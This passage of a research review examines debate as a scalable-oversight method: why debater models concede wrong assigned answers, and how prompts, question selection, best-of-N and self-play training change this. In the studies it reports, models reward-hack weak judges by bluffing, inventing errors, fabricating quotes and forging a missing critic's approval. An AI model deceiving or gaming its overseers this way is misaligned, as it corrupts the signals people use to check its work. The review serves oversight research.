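Sorkin's sequence changes the task, the preparation and the role at once, so we can't tell from its success which change matters. A simple test would be to remove one change at a time, for example by keeping the student role but skipping the list of mistakes.

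### How strong the evidence is

Sorkin reports "almost complete elimination" of self-defeating behaviour on the abstract algebra questions. The write-up links to a notebook with the prompts and data, but gives no sample size or concession rate for either the standard or the new prompts. Without a sample size, it's hard to know what "almost complete" means. If none of 20 solutions contained a concession, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and if none of 100 did, it could be as high as 3%.

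Sorkin identified self-defeating responses by reading them, and considers them easy to spot. Open admissions are, but hints and accidental blunders are harder. A solution without concessions may also be unconvincing. An experimenter who wants a competent liar needs to know whether the new solutions persuade a judge, and the write-up reports no test of this.

The biggest gap is that no opponent argued back. An opponent could answer the solution above by pointing out that three 6s make 18, which isn't a multiple of 15. The debater would then have to defend its false rule or change the subject, and the four prompts don't prepare it for either.

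In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), Wang, Yue and Sun had ChatGPT write a wrong solution to a problem, then gave that solution to a second copy, which played a user discussing the problem with the original model. The simulated user sometimes gave in quickly, even though it began with a complete argument. This suggests that Sorkin's method could fail in the same way, but it isn't a direct test, because both copies were told to find the correct answer together and neither had to win.

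### A larger test with simulated students

Education researchers also need convincing wrong solutions, to train teachers and test AI tutors. They often work with the same elements as Sorkin. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) has a model start from a misconception and simulate the reasoning and answer a student would produce. In *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025), the model starts from a student's wrong answer and plans the likely reasoning before writing it out.

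*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large test of Sorkin's idea. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to play a fully confident seventh-grade student who had reached a particular wrong answer to a word problem. The model had to choose one mistake silently, commit to it from the first sentence and keep every individual calculation correct. The prompt also banned words such as "wait", "actually" and "oops". If no plausible mistake led to the wrong answer, the model could reply that the answer was unreachable.

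Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the realism of the 26,584 resulting solutions. It gave 67.3% of them the top score and 23.8% the bottom one. The bottom score was reserved for two faults: using incoherent arithmetic to reach the wrong answer, or adding an unexplained step to reach it after finding, or clearly being about to find, the right one.

In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons and her husband gives her 5 more. She uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the student's answer is 4. Claude wrote the correct equation, x − 3 + 5 = 12, and solved it to get x = 10. It then said the package held 10 − 6 = 4 spoons. In a debate, this would be self-defeating because the speech contains the correct solution.

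A student could naturally get 4 by mistakenly subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12. Sorkin's second prompt might have helped Claude find this mistake, because it makes the model write out possible mistakes, whereas Ikram and colleagues told Claude to choose one silently. Nobody has compared the two instructions, so this is only a guess.

The researchers also checked whether each solution led to its wrong answer. They hid the final answer and had a small model, trained to continue students' flawed reasoning, complete the solution. The model recovered the intended answer for only 42.9% of the solutions. This probably understates the solutions' quality, because the model recovered the answer for only 70.2% of the dataset's existing student solutions. But sounding like a student's mistake isn't enough for a debater's argument, which also has to lead clearly to its assigned answer.

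Drafting several solutions helps. Ikram and colleagues requested 12 for each problem and kept those that passed both the realism and consistency checks. This left at least one usable solution for 1,848 questions, from a training set of 2,220 problems and wrong answers. These were school word problems, though, and the wrong answers came with existing student reasoning, so most of them probably had a plausible mistake behind them. An exam's incorrect options may not. If the assigned answer for the order of 6 were 7, for example, the model would find it harder to think of a mistake that a student might make.

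Their results on continuing a flawed solution are less encouraging for debates with several rounds. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to continue a student's unfinished work and preserve every mistake, it still reached the correct answer 70.4% of the time and the student's answer only 21.6% of the time. The small trained model reached the student's answer far more often, so the flawed work usually contained enough information to recover it. Unlike a debater, though, Opus wasn't given the answer it was supposed to reach, so the result shows how readily a strong model repairs a mistake but not how often it would concede in a debate.

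### Why the method needs an answer key

Sorkin calls the prompts universal because they contain nothing specific to algebra. But they can't be used for both sides of a debate. The second prompt describes the assigned answer as incorrect, so the experimenter has to know which answer is wrong. If the debater assigned the correct answer, 5, received the same prompts, it would calculate 5 and then have to explain what mistake could have led to it.

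This breaks the rule that both debaters should receive identical prompts, and rules the method out for real questions whose answer nobody knows.

The method could still be useful in research where the correct answers are known. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare a model's score for defending the true answer with its score for defending the false one. They write that prompts can make a model play either part "as long as we know the ground truth correct answer". They also warn that such experiments assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. Sorkin's prompts are meant to make that assumption more realistic.

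Even then, a judge who reads many debates could learn to recognize the wrong side by the confident student's style. The experimenter could also ask the debater on the right side for a student's solution, but the two debaters' earlier prompts would still differ.

### The same wording for both sides

A neutral version of the prompts could replace the second with "A student gave this answer. What line of reasoning could have led to it?" The third would ask for the most convincing line of reasoning instead of a mistake, and the fourth would ask for a complete solution without calling the solution incorrect. The debater assigned 5 could then explain the correct formula, while the debater assigned 3 could still come up with the mistaken rule about the greatest common divisor.

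The model might still identify 3 as wrong, particularly if it has just calculated 5 in reply to the first prompt. Dropping that prompt would remove the visible contradiction, but the model might then work out the right answer while writing its speech. Either way, any evidence that 3 is wrong would come from the model's own reasoning and not from the experimenter.

Some evidence suggests that neutral wording can produce wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions with the line "Hint: the answer is" and a wrong answer, then asked for a step-by-step solution that used the hint. On problems where the answer could be any number, they told it outright to write a wrong solution. After repeated attempts, they failed to get a wrong solution for only about 1% of examples across all the tasks.

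The solutions often weren't convincing, however. When asked to assess them, ChatGPT rejected between 73% and 90% of those on four logic and commonsense benchmarks, where the prompt used the hint. It rejected 64% of the solutions to school mathematics problems, where the prompt openly asked for errors. The tasks are too different for this to show that one wording works better. ChatGPT had solved all these problems correctly beforehand, so a judge with less knowledge might have accepted more of the wrong solutions.

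Another option is to give each debater a premise to argue from. The consultant prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* requires every argument to follow from one general belief and forbids consultants to assume the rival belief, even if this conflicts with what they know. The same template works for either side. For the debater assigned 3, the premise could be that a number's order is its greatest common divisor with 15. Each debater could first find its own premise in its scratchpad by answering the neutral question about a student's reasoning.

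No published experiment has tried this combination on exam questions. A fair trial would give both sides the neutral prompts over several rounds and compare the results with debates that use ordinary prompts. It would count both open concessions and blunders like the one with the spoons, and check whether the debater on the right side still argued as well as before. That debater doesn't need a plausible mistake, and if the new prompts lead it to write a student's vague explanation instead of a clear proof, the judge could become less accurate even though the wrong side's arguments haven't improved.

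## Changing the questions, turns and selection of speeches

In QuALITY, the question writer supplies a tempting wrong answer and the story contains quotes that seem to support it, so a debater arguing for that answer doesn't have to invent a plausible mistake. Choosing such questions is one way to help the wrong side without retraining the debater. Experimenters can also change the order of speeches, script the arguments, have debaters revise their drafts, select among drafts, or let the model pick its own answer.

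### Questions with a defensible wrong answer

The crowdworkers who wrote QuALITY's questions read each story in full and wrote four options per question, and they were encouraged to make the wrong ones difficult. Other workers then answered the questions and picked the best distractor from the options they hadn't chosen. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers got right, that most skimmers got wrong, and that every careful reader called answerable and unambiguous. They also dropped questions that needed little context. Michael and colleagues used a similar context filter to avoid questions that a single quote could settle.

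These filters favour questions where the whole story supports one answer but isolated passages can seem to support another. Such questions suit a debater who can show the judge only short quotes. Khan and colleagues say that using the best distractor makes concessions less likely for this reason, but they report no comparison with weaker distractors, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the choice of wrong answer and how much from having a long story to quote. This would be easy to test on QuALITY, since most questions have two other wrong options that the same model could defend.

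Good questions aren't enough, as the consultancy results of Michael and colleagues show. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so the stories often contained enough material for a convincing false case. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges either caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or got it to make a good argument for the other answer. The study had only 76 sessions with GPT-4 consultants, and a better prompt might have helped, but these figures suggest that a model can have material and still fail to use it.

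Detective mysteries are another source of defensible wrong answers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from four of them, in which one debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. They used votes from readers of a mystery website to choose the innocent suspect, taking the one with the most guilty votes after subtracting innocent votes. This is much like using QuALITY's best distractor. They also generated two incriminating and two exculpatory reasons for each suspect, with two interpretations of the facts behind each reason, so both debaters had material to start from.

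Choosing questions this way means the results apply most directly to questions whose wrong answers are easy to defend. They may not carry over to mathematics or science, where debaters need other kinds of evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematical debates and experimental data for physics. Such tools could make wrong answers harder to defend, because a correct calculation can't support a false answer in the way a selective quote can. Debaters may therefore concede more often in an experiment that uses algebra instead of stories, even if the judge gets equally reliable evidence in both.

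Filtering for defensible wrong answers can also let in questions whose official answer is doubtful. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated 10% of the official answers as completely arguable after their debates, and another 3% as more likely wrong than right. On those questions, a debater on the supposed wrong side may hold firm because it has a good case, so its firmness is little evidence of whether it can defend a falsehood.

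### The order of speeches

Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements before either could read the other's. They did this because a debater who spoke first could bias how the judge saw the question, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could build a story around the honest debater's argument instead of coming up with its own case. The judge also saw neither speech until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have shown the judge which debater was dishonest.

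Simultaneous openings were meant to make lying harder for models that were willing to lie, so they could either raise or lower a reluctant model's concession rate. The model states a case before anyone attacks it, and may then defend that case in later rounds. But a model that can't think of a case has nothing else to talk about in its opening, whereas a second speaker could criticise the first speech. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, about a fifth of the language models' concessions came in the first message, so simultaneous openings wouldn't prevent all of them. None of these studies compares concession rates between simultaneous and sequential openings.

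Michael and colleagues had debaters take turns in the later speeches because this keeps the debate to one line of argument and makes it easier for the judge to follow. When every round is simultaneous, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, neither debater can answer the other's final speech.

Shorter debates would give an opponent less time to push a debater into conceding, but they might also be less useful. Michael and colleagues discuss earlier QuALITY experiments with one or two turns, in which debate didn't significantly improve human accuracy. They suspect that the debaters were less careful because they didn't expect to defend their arguments for long. But the judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may just have paid less attention to the debaters.

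The scoring rule can encourage self-defeating speeches too. Michael and colleagues scored a debater by

log₂(p),

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Judges lost 0.05 points for every extra round, but debaters didn't. The researchers worried that a debater who expected to lose would otherwise try to lose faster, perhaps by arguing badly. At 0.05 points a round the temptation would have been slight, because letting p fall from 10% to 5% costs a full point, as much as 20 extra rounds. At half a point a round, a debater would break even by saving just two. Anyone who rewards models for keeping debates short should therefore check that the reward doesn't also favour giving up.

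Speaking order may also affect the judge. In the detective debates, where the debaters take turns from the start, people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But Liu and colleagues fixed the order within each mystery, with the correct debater always speaking first in two mysteries and second in the other two, so people may have done worse on the second pair because those mysteries were harder. Trying both orders on every mystery would have been better.

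### Scripted arguments

A debater can't easily argue for its opponent's side if someone else chooses its arguments. Liu and colleagues gave their debaters a content plan, which specified the argument and evidence for each speech and left the wording to the model. A separate style plan controlled how the model expressed the argument.

The plans, however, were meant to keep the substance of each argument nearly constant while the researchers tested whether four rhetorical tricks could sway human judges: anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon and wordiness. Any protection against drift towards the opponent's side would be a by-product.

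Each debate had six speeches, in which the two sides took turns reconstructing the scene, then making their accusations, then rebutting each other. The researchers first generated a plain version, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in the chosen style and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Among 369 participants, who each judged one debate, the tricks shifted decisions by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

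A content plan should reduce non-advocacy because it tells the model what to argue in every speech. It should also make concessions less likely, because the model doesn't have to find arguments itself. Both inferences are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them, because a language model also graded every debate and the researchers regenerated any in which either side fell short of the quality standard. That check would probably have removed speeches that abandoned their side, whether or not the plans had made such speeches rarer.

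Judges did find these debates difficult. Averaged over both speaking orders, they were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. That might be because the scripts gave the wrong side a competent case, but the way the debates were selected could also explain it. The researchers chose suspects who had fooled other readers, and kept only the manipulated debates that changed at least one model judge's decision in the intended direction.

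The main drawback of scripting is that the debaters no longer really respond to each other. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the original version. This is acceptable in a test of how people judge arguments, but a test of debate needs an opponent that can attack what the other side has just written.

Scripts can also depend on an answer key. The researchers used the solution to each mystery when generating the reasons for and against the suspects. Researchers could instead ask a model for the best case for each answer without revealing which is correct, but then the model writing the script might concede, rather than the debater.

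### Revision after criticism

Critique-and-refinement is meant to repair weak speeches before the judge sees them. A critic that can read the story writes several comments on a draft. A scoring model picks the most helpful comment, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft. The critic's job includes pointing out passages that accidentally help the opponent, so it should catch some self-defeating speeches.

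But revision also made concessions more common, because the critic could request changes that were impossible to make. Khan and colleagues report that minor wording changes, especially in consultancy, sometimes raised the share of questions affected by concessions by 2 to 3 percentage points, which would be 8 to 12 more questions in a set of 400.

They found that four changes helped:

- **Repeat the answer.** The message asking for a rewrite states the debater's assigned answer again.
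- **Forbid concessions.** The message explicitly tells the debater not to concede.
- **Make the advice optional.** The debater can ignore any part of the critique that would compromise its argument.
- **Change the critic's job.** The critic must help the debater keep arguing for its side. If there are no quotes to support that side, it suggests a way to argue without them.

The last two changes address the cause most directly, since they remove demands that the debater can't meet. Debaters seem to have followed criticism too readily in general. When the critic made five points instead of two, the debaters tried to include all five and ignored the word limit. Khan and colleagues don't separate the effects of the four changes, so one change may have produced most of the improvement.

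A debater that takes the advice to argue without quotes may avoid conceding but still lose, because a judge who trusts only verified quotes may not be persuaded. This is a better outcome for the experiment than a concession, because the judge has to reject an argument.

### Choosing among several drafts

Best-of-N leaves the drafts as they are and selects one. For each speech, Khan and colleagues used this procedure:

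1. **Write the drafts.** The debater writes N candidate speeches, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random when N is greater than 1. To get enough speeches of the right length, the program requests three candidates for every draft it needs.
2. **Prepare them for the judge.** The program removes the scratchpad and marks each quote as verified or unverified.
3. **Add a dummy opponent.** The real opponent is writing at the same time, so its speech isn't available yet. The program puts each draft next to a stock reply, which only asserts that the opponent's own answer is best.
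4. **Score each draft.** A scoring model that hasn't read the story sees the debate so far, the draft and the stock reply, and must choose an answer. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the debater's answer.
5. **Use the winner.** The highest-scoring draft goes into the debate, and the program discards the rest.

In one of their examples, two drafts about the supposed alien Gorb scored −0.00015 and −0.048. These scores correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first draft won. Both probabilities are high because the dummy opponent makes no case. If a third draft had admitted that the opponent was right, the scoring model might have given the debater's answer a probability of only 2%, for a score of about −3.9.

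This is why best-of-N should discard most open concessions. Suppose each draft has probability p of conceding, independently of the others, and the scoring model always prefers a draft that doesn't concede. A concession then reaches the judge only if all N drafts concede, which has probability

p^N.

Best-of-N can remove occasional concessions much more easily than persistent ones. If p, the chance that a draft concedes, is 20%, selecting from 4 drafts reduces the concession rate to 0.16%, and selecting from 16 makes it negligible. But the model may concede almost every time on some questions. If p is 95% on such a question, there is still a 44% chance that all 16 drafts concede.

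Selection by a scoring model should be less effective against accidental blunders. A draft might quote a line that refutes its own side and confidently explain it away. This draft could score highest, because the scoring model has no access to the story and the dummy opponent won't point out the problem. The risk is greatest in the first round, because in later rounds the scoring model's input also includes the real opponent's earlier speeches.

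All of this is inference. Khan and colleagues write that best-of-N discards unpersuasive arguments for the wrong side, but they don't report how many drafts conceded or how many selected speeches still did. They did measure win rates, and the table shows those for some of their matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. "Single draft" means one speech with no selection or revision.

| Model | First debater | Second debater | First debater's win rate |
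|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Best of 4 drafts | Single draft | 59.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best of 16 drafts | Best of 4 drafts | 55.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Revised, best of 2 critiques | Single draft | 54.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4 drafts | Revised, best of 16 critiques | 56.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Revised, best of 16 critiques | Single draft | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 16 drafts | Best of 8 drafts | 50.4% |

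Removing concessions probably explains only a small part of these gains. Suppose the judge would be right 65% of the time if nobody conceded. For concessions alone to explain Claude 2.1's 59.9% win rate with four drafts, the single-draft version would have had to concede in about 57% of the debates where it argued the wrong side, and selection would have had to remove every one of those concessions. But the researchers describe self-defeating behaviour on QuALITY as rare, so selection must have worked mostly by choosing better arguments.

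Choosing among drafts also worked better than revising them. A GPT-4-Turbo debater that revised its speeches after the best of 16 critiques did no better than one that used its first draft. Concessions left in the revised speeches may have contributed, but so could poor critiques. Experimenters can also have the debater write several revisions and then choose among them, which should filter out some of the concessions that a critique causes. In the tournament, though, choosing from more drafts worked better than combining the two methods this way, for the same number of calls to the debater.

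Best-of-N requires many extra generations, since choosing from 16 drafts means requesting 48 candidates for every speech. It also tailors speeches to a particular judge. When Khan and colleagues used a different model for scoring than for judging, judge accuracy fell. Best-of-N can also hide how often the debater concedes, because someone reading the finished debates won't see the drafts that conceded. Counting concessions among all the drafts would give a much better estimate of the model's own tendency to concede, and would show how many conceding drafts the scoring model rejects.

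### Letting the model choose its answer

Another option is open consultancy, in which a model picks its own answer and argues for it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which an evaluator reads the model's answer and justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. That estimate is the model's training reward, so the model learns to be convincing. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the term for the same arrangement without necessarily including the training.

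In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, so it should concede only if it comes to favor a different one. This also resembles ordinary use, in which people ask a model for its answer instead of telling it what to argue.

The drawback is that the judge sees far fewer wrong answers. Suppose the model picks the right answer in a share k of cases. If the judge accepts right answers with probability t and rejects wrong ones with probability r, judge accuracy is

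kt + (1 − k)r.

When answers are assigned, half of them are right (k = 0.5), so a judge who raises r, the rate of rejecting wrong answers, from 20% to 60% gains 20 percentage points in accuracy. If the model chooses its answer and is right 90% of the time, the same improvement adds only 4 points, and an experimenter would need about 1,000 questions to see 100 wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues note that assigning answers gives an experiment equal power to study cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

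A judge can also do well by trusting the model. Recchia and colleagues tested this kind of setting with 192 online participants, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they could question it freely. Before doing so, half of them also read GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

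Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when GPT-4's own answer was wrong. Those cases matter most for oversight, and an average over all questions can easily hide them. The intervention also brings back the original problem, because GPT-4 has to argue for an answer it wouldn't have chosen. Recchia and colleagues say that even the untrained form of open consultancy was hard to beat reliably, both in their study and in the one by Kenton and colleagues.

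Open debate adds an opponent, and its effect depends on how that opponent's answer is chosen. If both debaters choose freely, two copies of the same model will often choose the same answer and have nothing to debate. If one debater chooses and the other must take the opposite answer, the second debater has to defend a falsehood whenever the first chooses correctly. With a model that is right 90% of the time, that happens in 90% of debates. The second debater's concessions would then make the first look convincing, usually when the first is right anyway.

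An experimenter could get sincere defenders of wrong answers by keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong and having that model defend its own answers. But if the opponent is a copy of that model, it would probably believe the wrong answer too, and might concede while defending the right one. A different model could avoid this if it knows the right answer. The two debaters might then differ in skill, so the experimenter would need to check whether the judge had found the truth or just preferred the better debater.

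## Training debaters to hold their side

Best-of-N discards drafts that concede, but the model is just as likely to write another one for its next speech. Training can change this by rewarding the debater for persuading the judge. A speech that gives up the assigned answer then gets less reward than one that defends it, so the model gradually becomes less likely to concede.

### Two speeches and a reward

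Suppose a debater has to argue that the order of 6 modulo 15 is 3, and only ever writes one of two speeches. After the shared-factor argument, the judge gives the answer 3 a probability of 35%. After a speech admitting that the order is 5, the judge gives it 5%. If the reward is the judge's probability, and the debater concedes with probability p, its average reward is

0.05p + 0.35(1 − p).

This rises as p falls. The judge still rates 3 as probably wrong after hearing the defence, but training reinforces the defence because it does better than conceding.

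Reinforcement learning changes p in small steps. In its simplest form, the average change in the log-odds of conceding, log(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

p(1 − p)(0.05 − 0.35) = −0.30p(1 − p).

For a debater that concedes 20% of the time, this is −0.048. For one that concedes 99% of the time, it is about −0.003, so learning starts 16 times more slowly. For one that always concedes, it is zero, because the model never writes the defence, so training has nothing to reinforce.

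A debater therefore has to hold its side at least occasionally before training can teach it to do so reliably. This could be a problem on exam questions, where models often can't find a case for the wrong answer. Sorkin's prompts might supply the speeches that training needs, and so might examples from debaters who didn't concede.

### From imitation to self-play

Khan and colleagues used imitation alone, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 speeches by human debaters, with questions about magazine articles short enough for the model to read. The model became a more skilful debater but didn't outperform Claude 2.0 in a round-robin tournament. The comparison measured skill, not concessions, so the model may have improved by holding its side more often or just by arguing better. Imitation also doesn't reward winning, so the model learns from weak speeches as well as good ones.

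*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters with a reward. A model based on Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers to a QuALITY question, without seeing the opposing argument. The reward for each argument was the judge's log-odds for the answer it defended. An additional reward from a preference model proved unnecessary. Log-odds penalise open concessions heavily. In the example above, the defence would receive −0.6 and the concession −2.9.

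The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, but Radhakrishnan gives no concession rate. Before the team also trained the judge, the debater picked up a habit of opening its arguments for wrong answers with a phrase like "At first glance", then acknowledging that the other answer might appear correct. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have identified the wrong side from its opening words. A reward for persuasion removes such a giveaway only if it makes the judge less likely to side with the debater, and here the judge favored the phrase, so the reward reinforced it.

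Training the judge in parallel solved this problem. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge given no arguments stayed at about 67%. This improvement came from training the judge on the correct answers to other questions. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find one. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on QuALITY debates with two speeches per side:

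1. **Imitate.** The model learned from 564 speeches by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with ordinary instruction-following examples.
2. **Branch.** It then debated a copy of itself. Whenever one side had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. **Score.** A fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judged every branch. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer, over all the branches that contained the speech.
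4. **Update.** The researchers trained the model to prefer the better speech in each pair, using a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons between responses.

Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches have rewards r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring the first is

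1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

For the two speeches about the order of 6, the difference is 0.30 and the target is 89%. A pair of speeches with almost equal rewards would have a target near 50%, so it would teach the model little. The researchers also tried log-odds as the reward, which penalizes concessions more harshly, but the resulting debater won only 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.

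The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version trained only by imitation. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 questions, but it didn't improve for consultants trained in a similar way.

Arnesen and colleagues didn't measure concessions, and there may have been few to remove. Each GPT-4-Turbo speech in step 1 was the best of 32 drafts, and choosing the best should already have filtered out most concessions. The improvement more likely came from using more evidence, since the trained debater quoted 96% more words than the imitation-only version.

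Another of their results suggests that these debaters mostly held their sides. When the researchers let the imitation-trained model choose which answer to defend, it chose the wrong one for 34% of the questions. If debaters conceded whenever they preferred the other answer, the debater defending the right answer would concede on all of these questions, and the judge would almost always be wrong. Instead, the judge was right 65.7% of the time. But the choice is only a rough measure of belief, because the model had learned to defend answers, not to pick them.

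### A critic that stopped conceding

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training reduces concessions. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

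The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which commented on it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was the share that rejected it.

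The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, so it was on the wrong side whenever the solution was right. At the peak of training, this happened in about three-quarters of debates.

Kenton and colleagues observed that the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. They give no rates. Not all of the early concessions reflected reluctance to argue, because the default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. But confirming a solution earned almost no reward, and training overrode the instruction. A second prompt told the critic never to suggest that a solution was right, and critics with either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

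In some runs, the solver was initially prompted to mislead the judge by reaching a wrong answer and hiding the mistake. Early in training, it sometimes revealed the deception with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". These remarks stopped because the solver learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problem correctly, not because it got better at deceiving. It could do this because it was free to change its answer, unlike a debater who is assigned one.

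A critic with a misleading prompt had to attack correct solutions and defend incorrect ones. At first it was vague, overlooked obvious errors and sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. Those concessions are hard to interpret because its instructions included defending flawed solutions. By the end of training, it was inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing frequently. The researchers had deliberately weakened the judge in these runs, and it accepted many of the bluffs and became less reliable. The solver's accuracy still improved by about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

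### When the liar improves too

Training a debater never to concede may also make it better at defending falsehoods. The accuracy of the judge's verdict then depends on whether the opponent can expose those falsehoods and the judge can recognize them.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters on both sides, so the 4-point rise in judge accuracy means that training helped the right side more than the wrong side. If training also removed some of the wrong side's concessions, accuracy in the remaining debates rose by more than 4 points.

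But the right side seems to have won mainly because it had better evidence, not because it refuted its opponent. Judges were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, with no chance to reply. They were nearly as accurate when they read arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's (75%, compared with 77% for debate). The right side's advantage might disappear on questions where a determined liar can find equally good quotes.

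Kenton and colleagues mainly studied what happens to the judge. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how closely its verdicts matched the truth. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Without a critic, it fell steadily as the solver learned to fool the judge. The solver even began to forge approval from the missing critic, which the prompts called Bob. One wrong solution that the judge accepted included the words "Bob can't find flaws". With a critic, the coefficient remained stable for much longer.

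The solver also benefited from training with a critic. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The 2-point difference is small, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The benefit was clearer after the peak, when accuracy stayed nearly as high with a critic but declined without one.

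The balance between the players depended on a word limit, though. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them.

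When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, even an ordinary critic learned to make up quotes from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised its accuracy almost to the level it reached under the stronger judge without a reply.

A critic trained to help can also have difficulty persuading a weak judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, as determined by an answer key. The critic learned slowly, although another version easily learned to classify the same kind of solutions as right or wrong. The model could evidently tell whether a solution was right before it could convince the judge.

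*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, suggests when a judge can benefit from a critic. It tests existing models on programming and logic problems without training them, and the critic chooses whether to agree with a solution. No model has to defend an assigned falsehood, so the usual kind of concession doesn't arise.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where the score rose, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and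 the judge did less checking after the critic spoke. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

These results also suggest that training a critic to attack every solution can remove a useful signal. When a critic is free to agree, its agreement is evidence that the solution is right. Without that evidence, the judge has to evaluate each objection on its merits.

Using one model for both roles also carries a practical risk. In the DeepMind study, the model that learned to solve problems also learned to bluff as the critic. Kenton and colleagues leave the broader effects of debate training on deception to future work. Arnesen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so experimenters could remove them and keep the original assistant separate from the debater.

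### Helpful-only debaters

Experimenters could start with a helpful-only model, as Khan and colleagues suggest, instead of training a reluctant debater to win. This should work best against refusals. It may do less to reduce concessions, since such a model may still have learned to correct errors. It also wouldn't give the debater an argument for a wrong answer.

The two remedies could work together. Suppose that, on some hard set of questions, a helpful-only model conceded 90% of the time and an ordinary assistant conceded 99% of the time. The formula above implies that self-play would initially reduce the helpful-only model's log-odds of conceding about nine times faster than the assistant's.

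None of these training studies compares a helpful-only debater with an ordinary one. The DeepMind study's debater comes closest to being informative, because it started from a model trained on example responses but not yet with the study's reinforcement learning. It still conceded often at first, but its prompt had asked it to confirm correct solutions, and its examples may also have taught honesty.

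Experimenters could extend the earlier proposed comparison of an RLHF model with a helpful-only version by training both through self-play and counting their concessions throughout. If the helpful-only model conceded less at first, but both models ended with almost no concessions and defended wrong answers equally well, experimenters could use the RLHF model and avoid handling one that doesn't refuse harmful requests.
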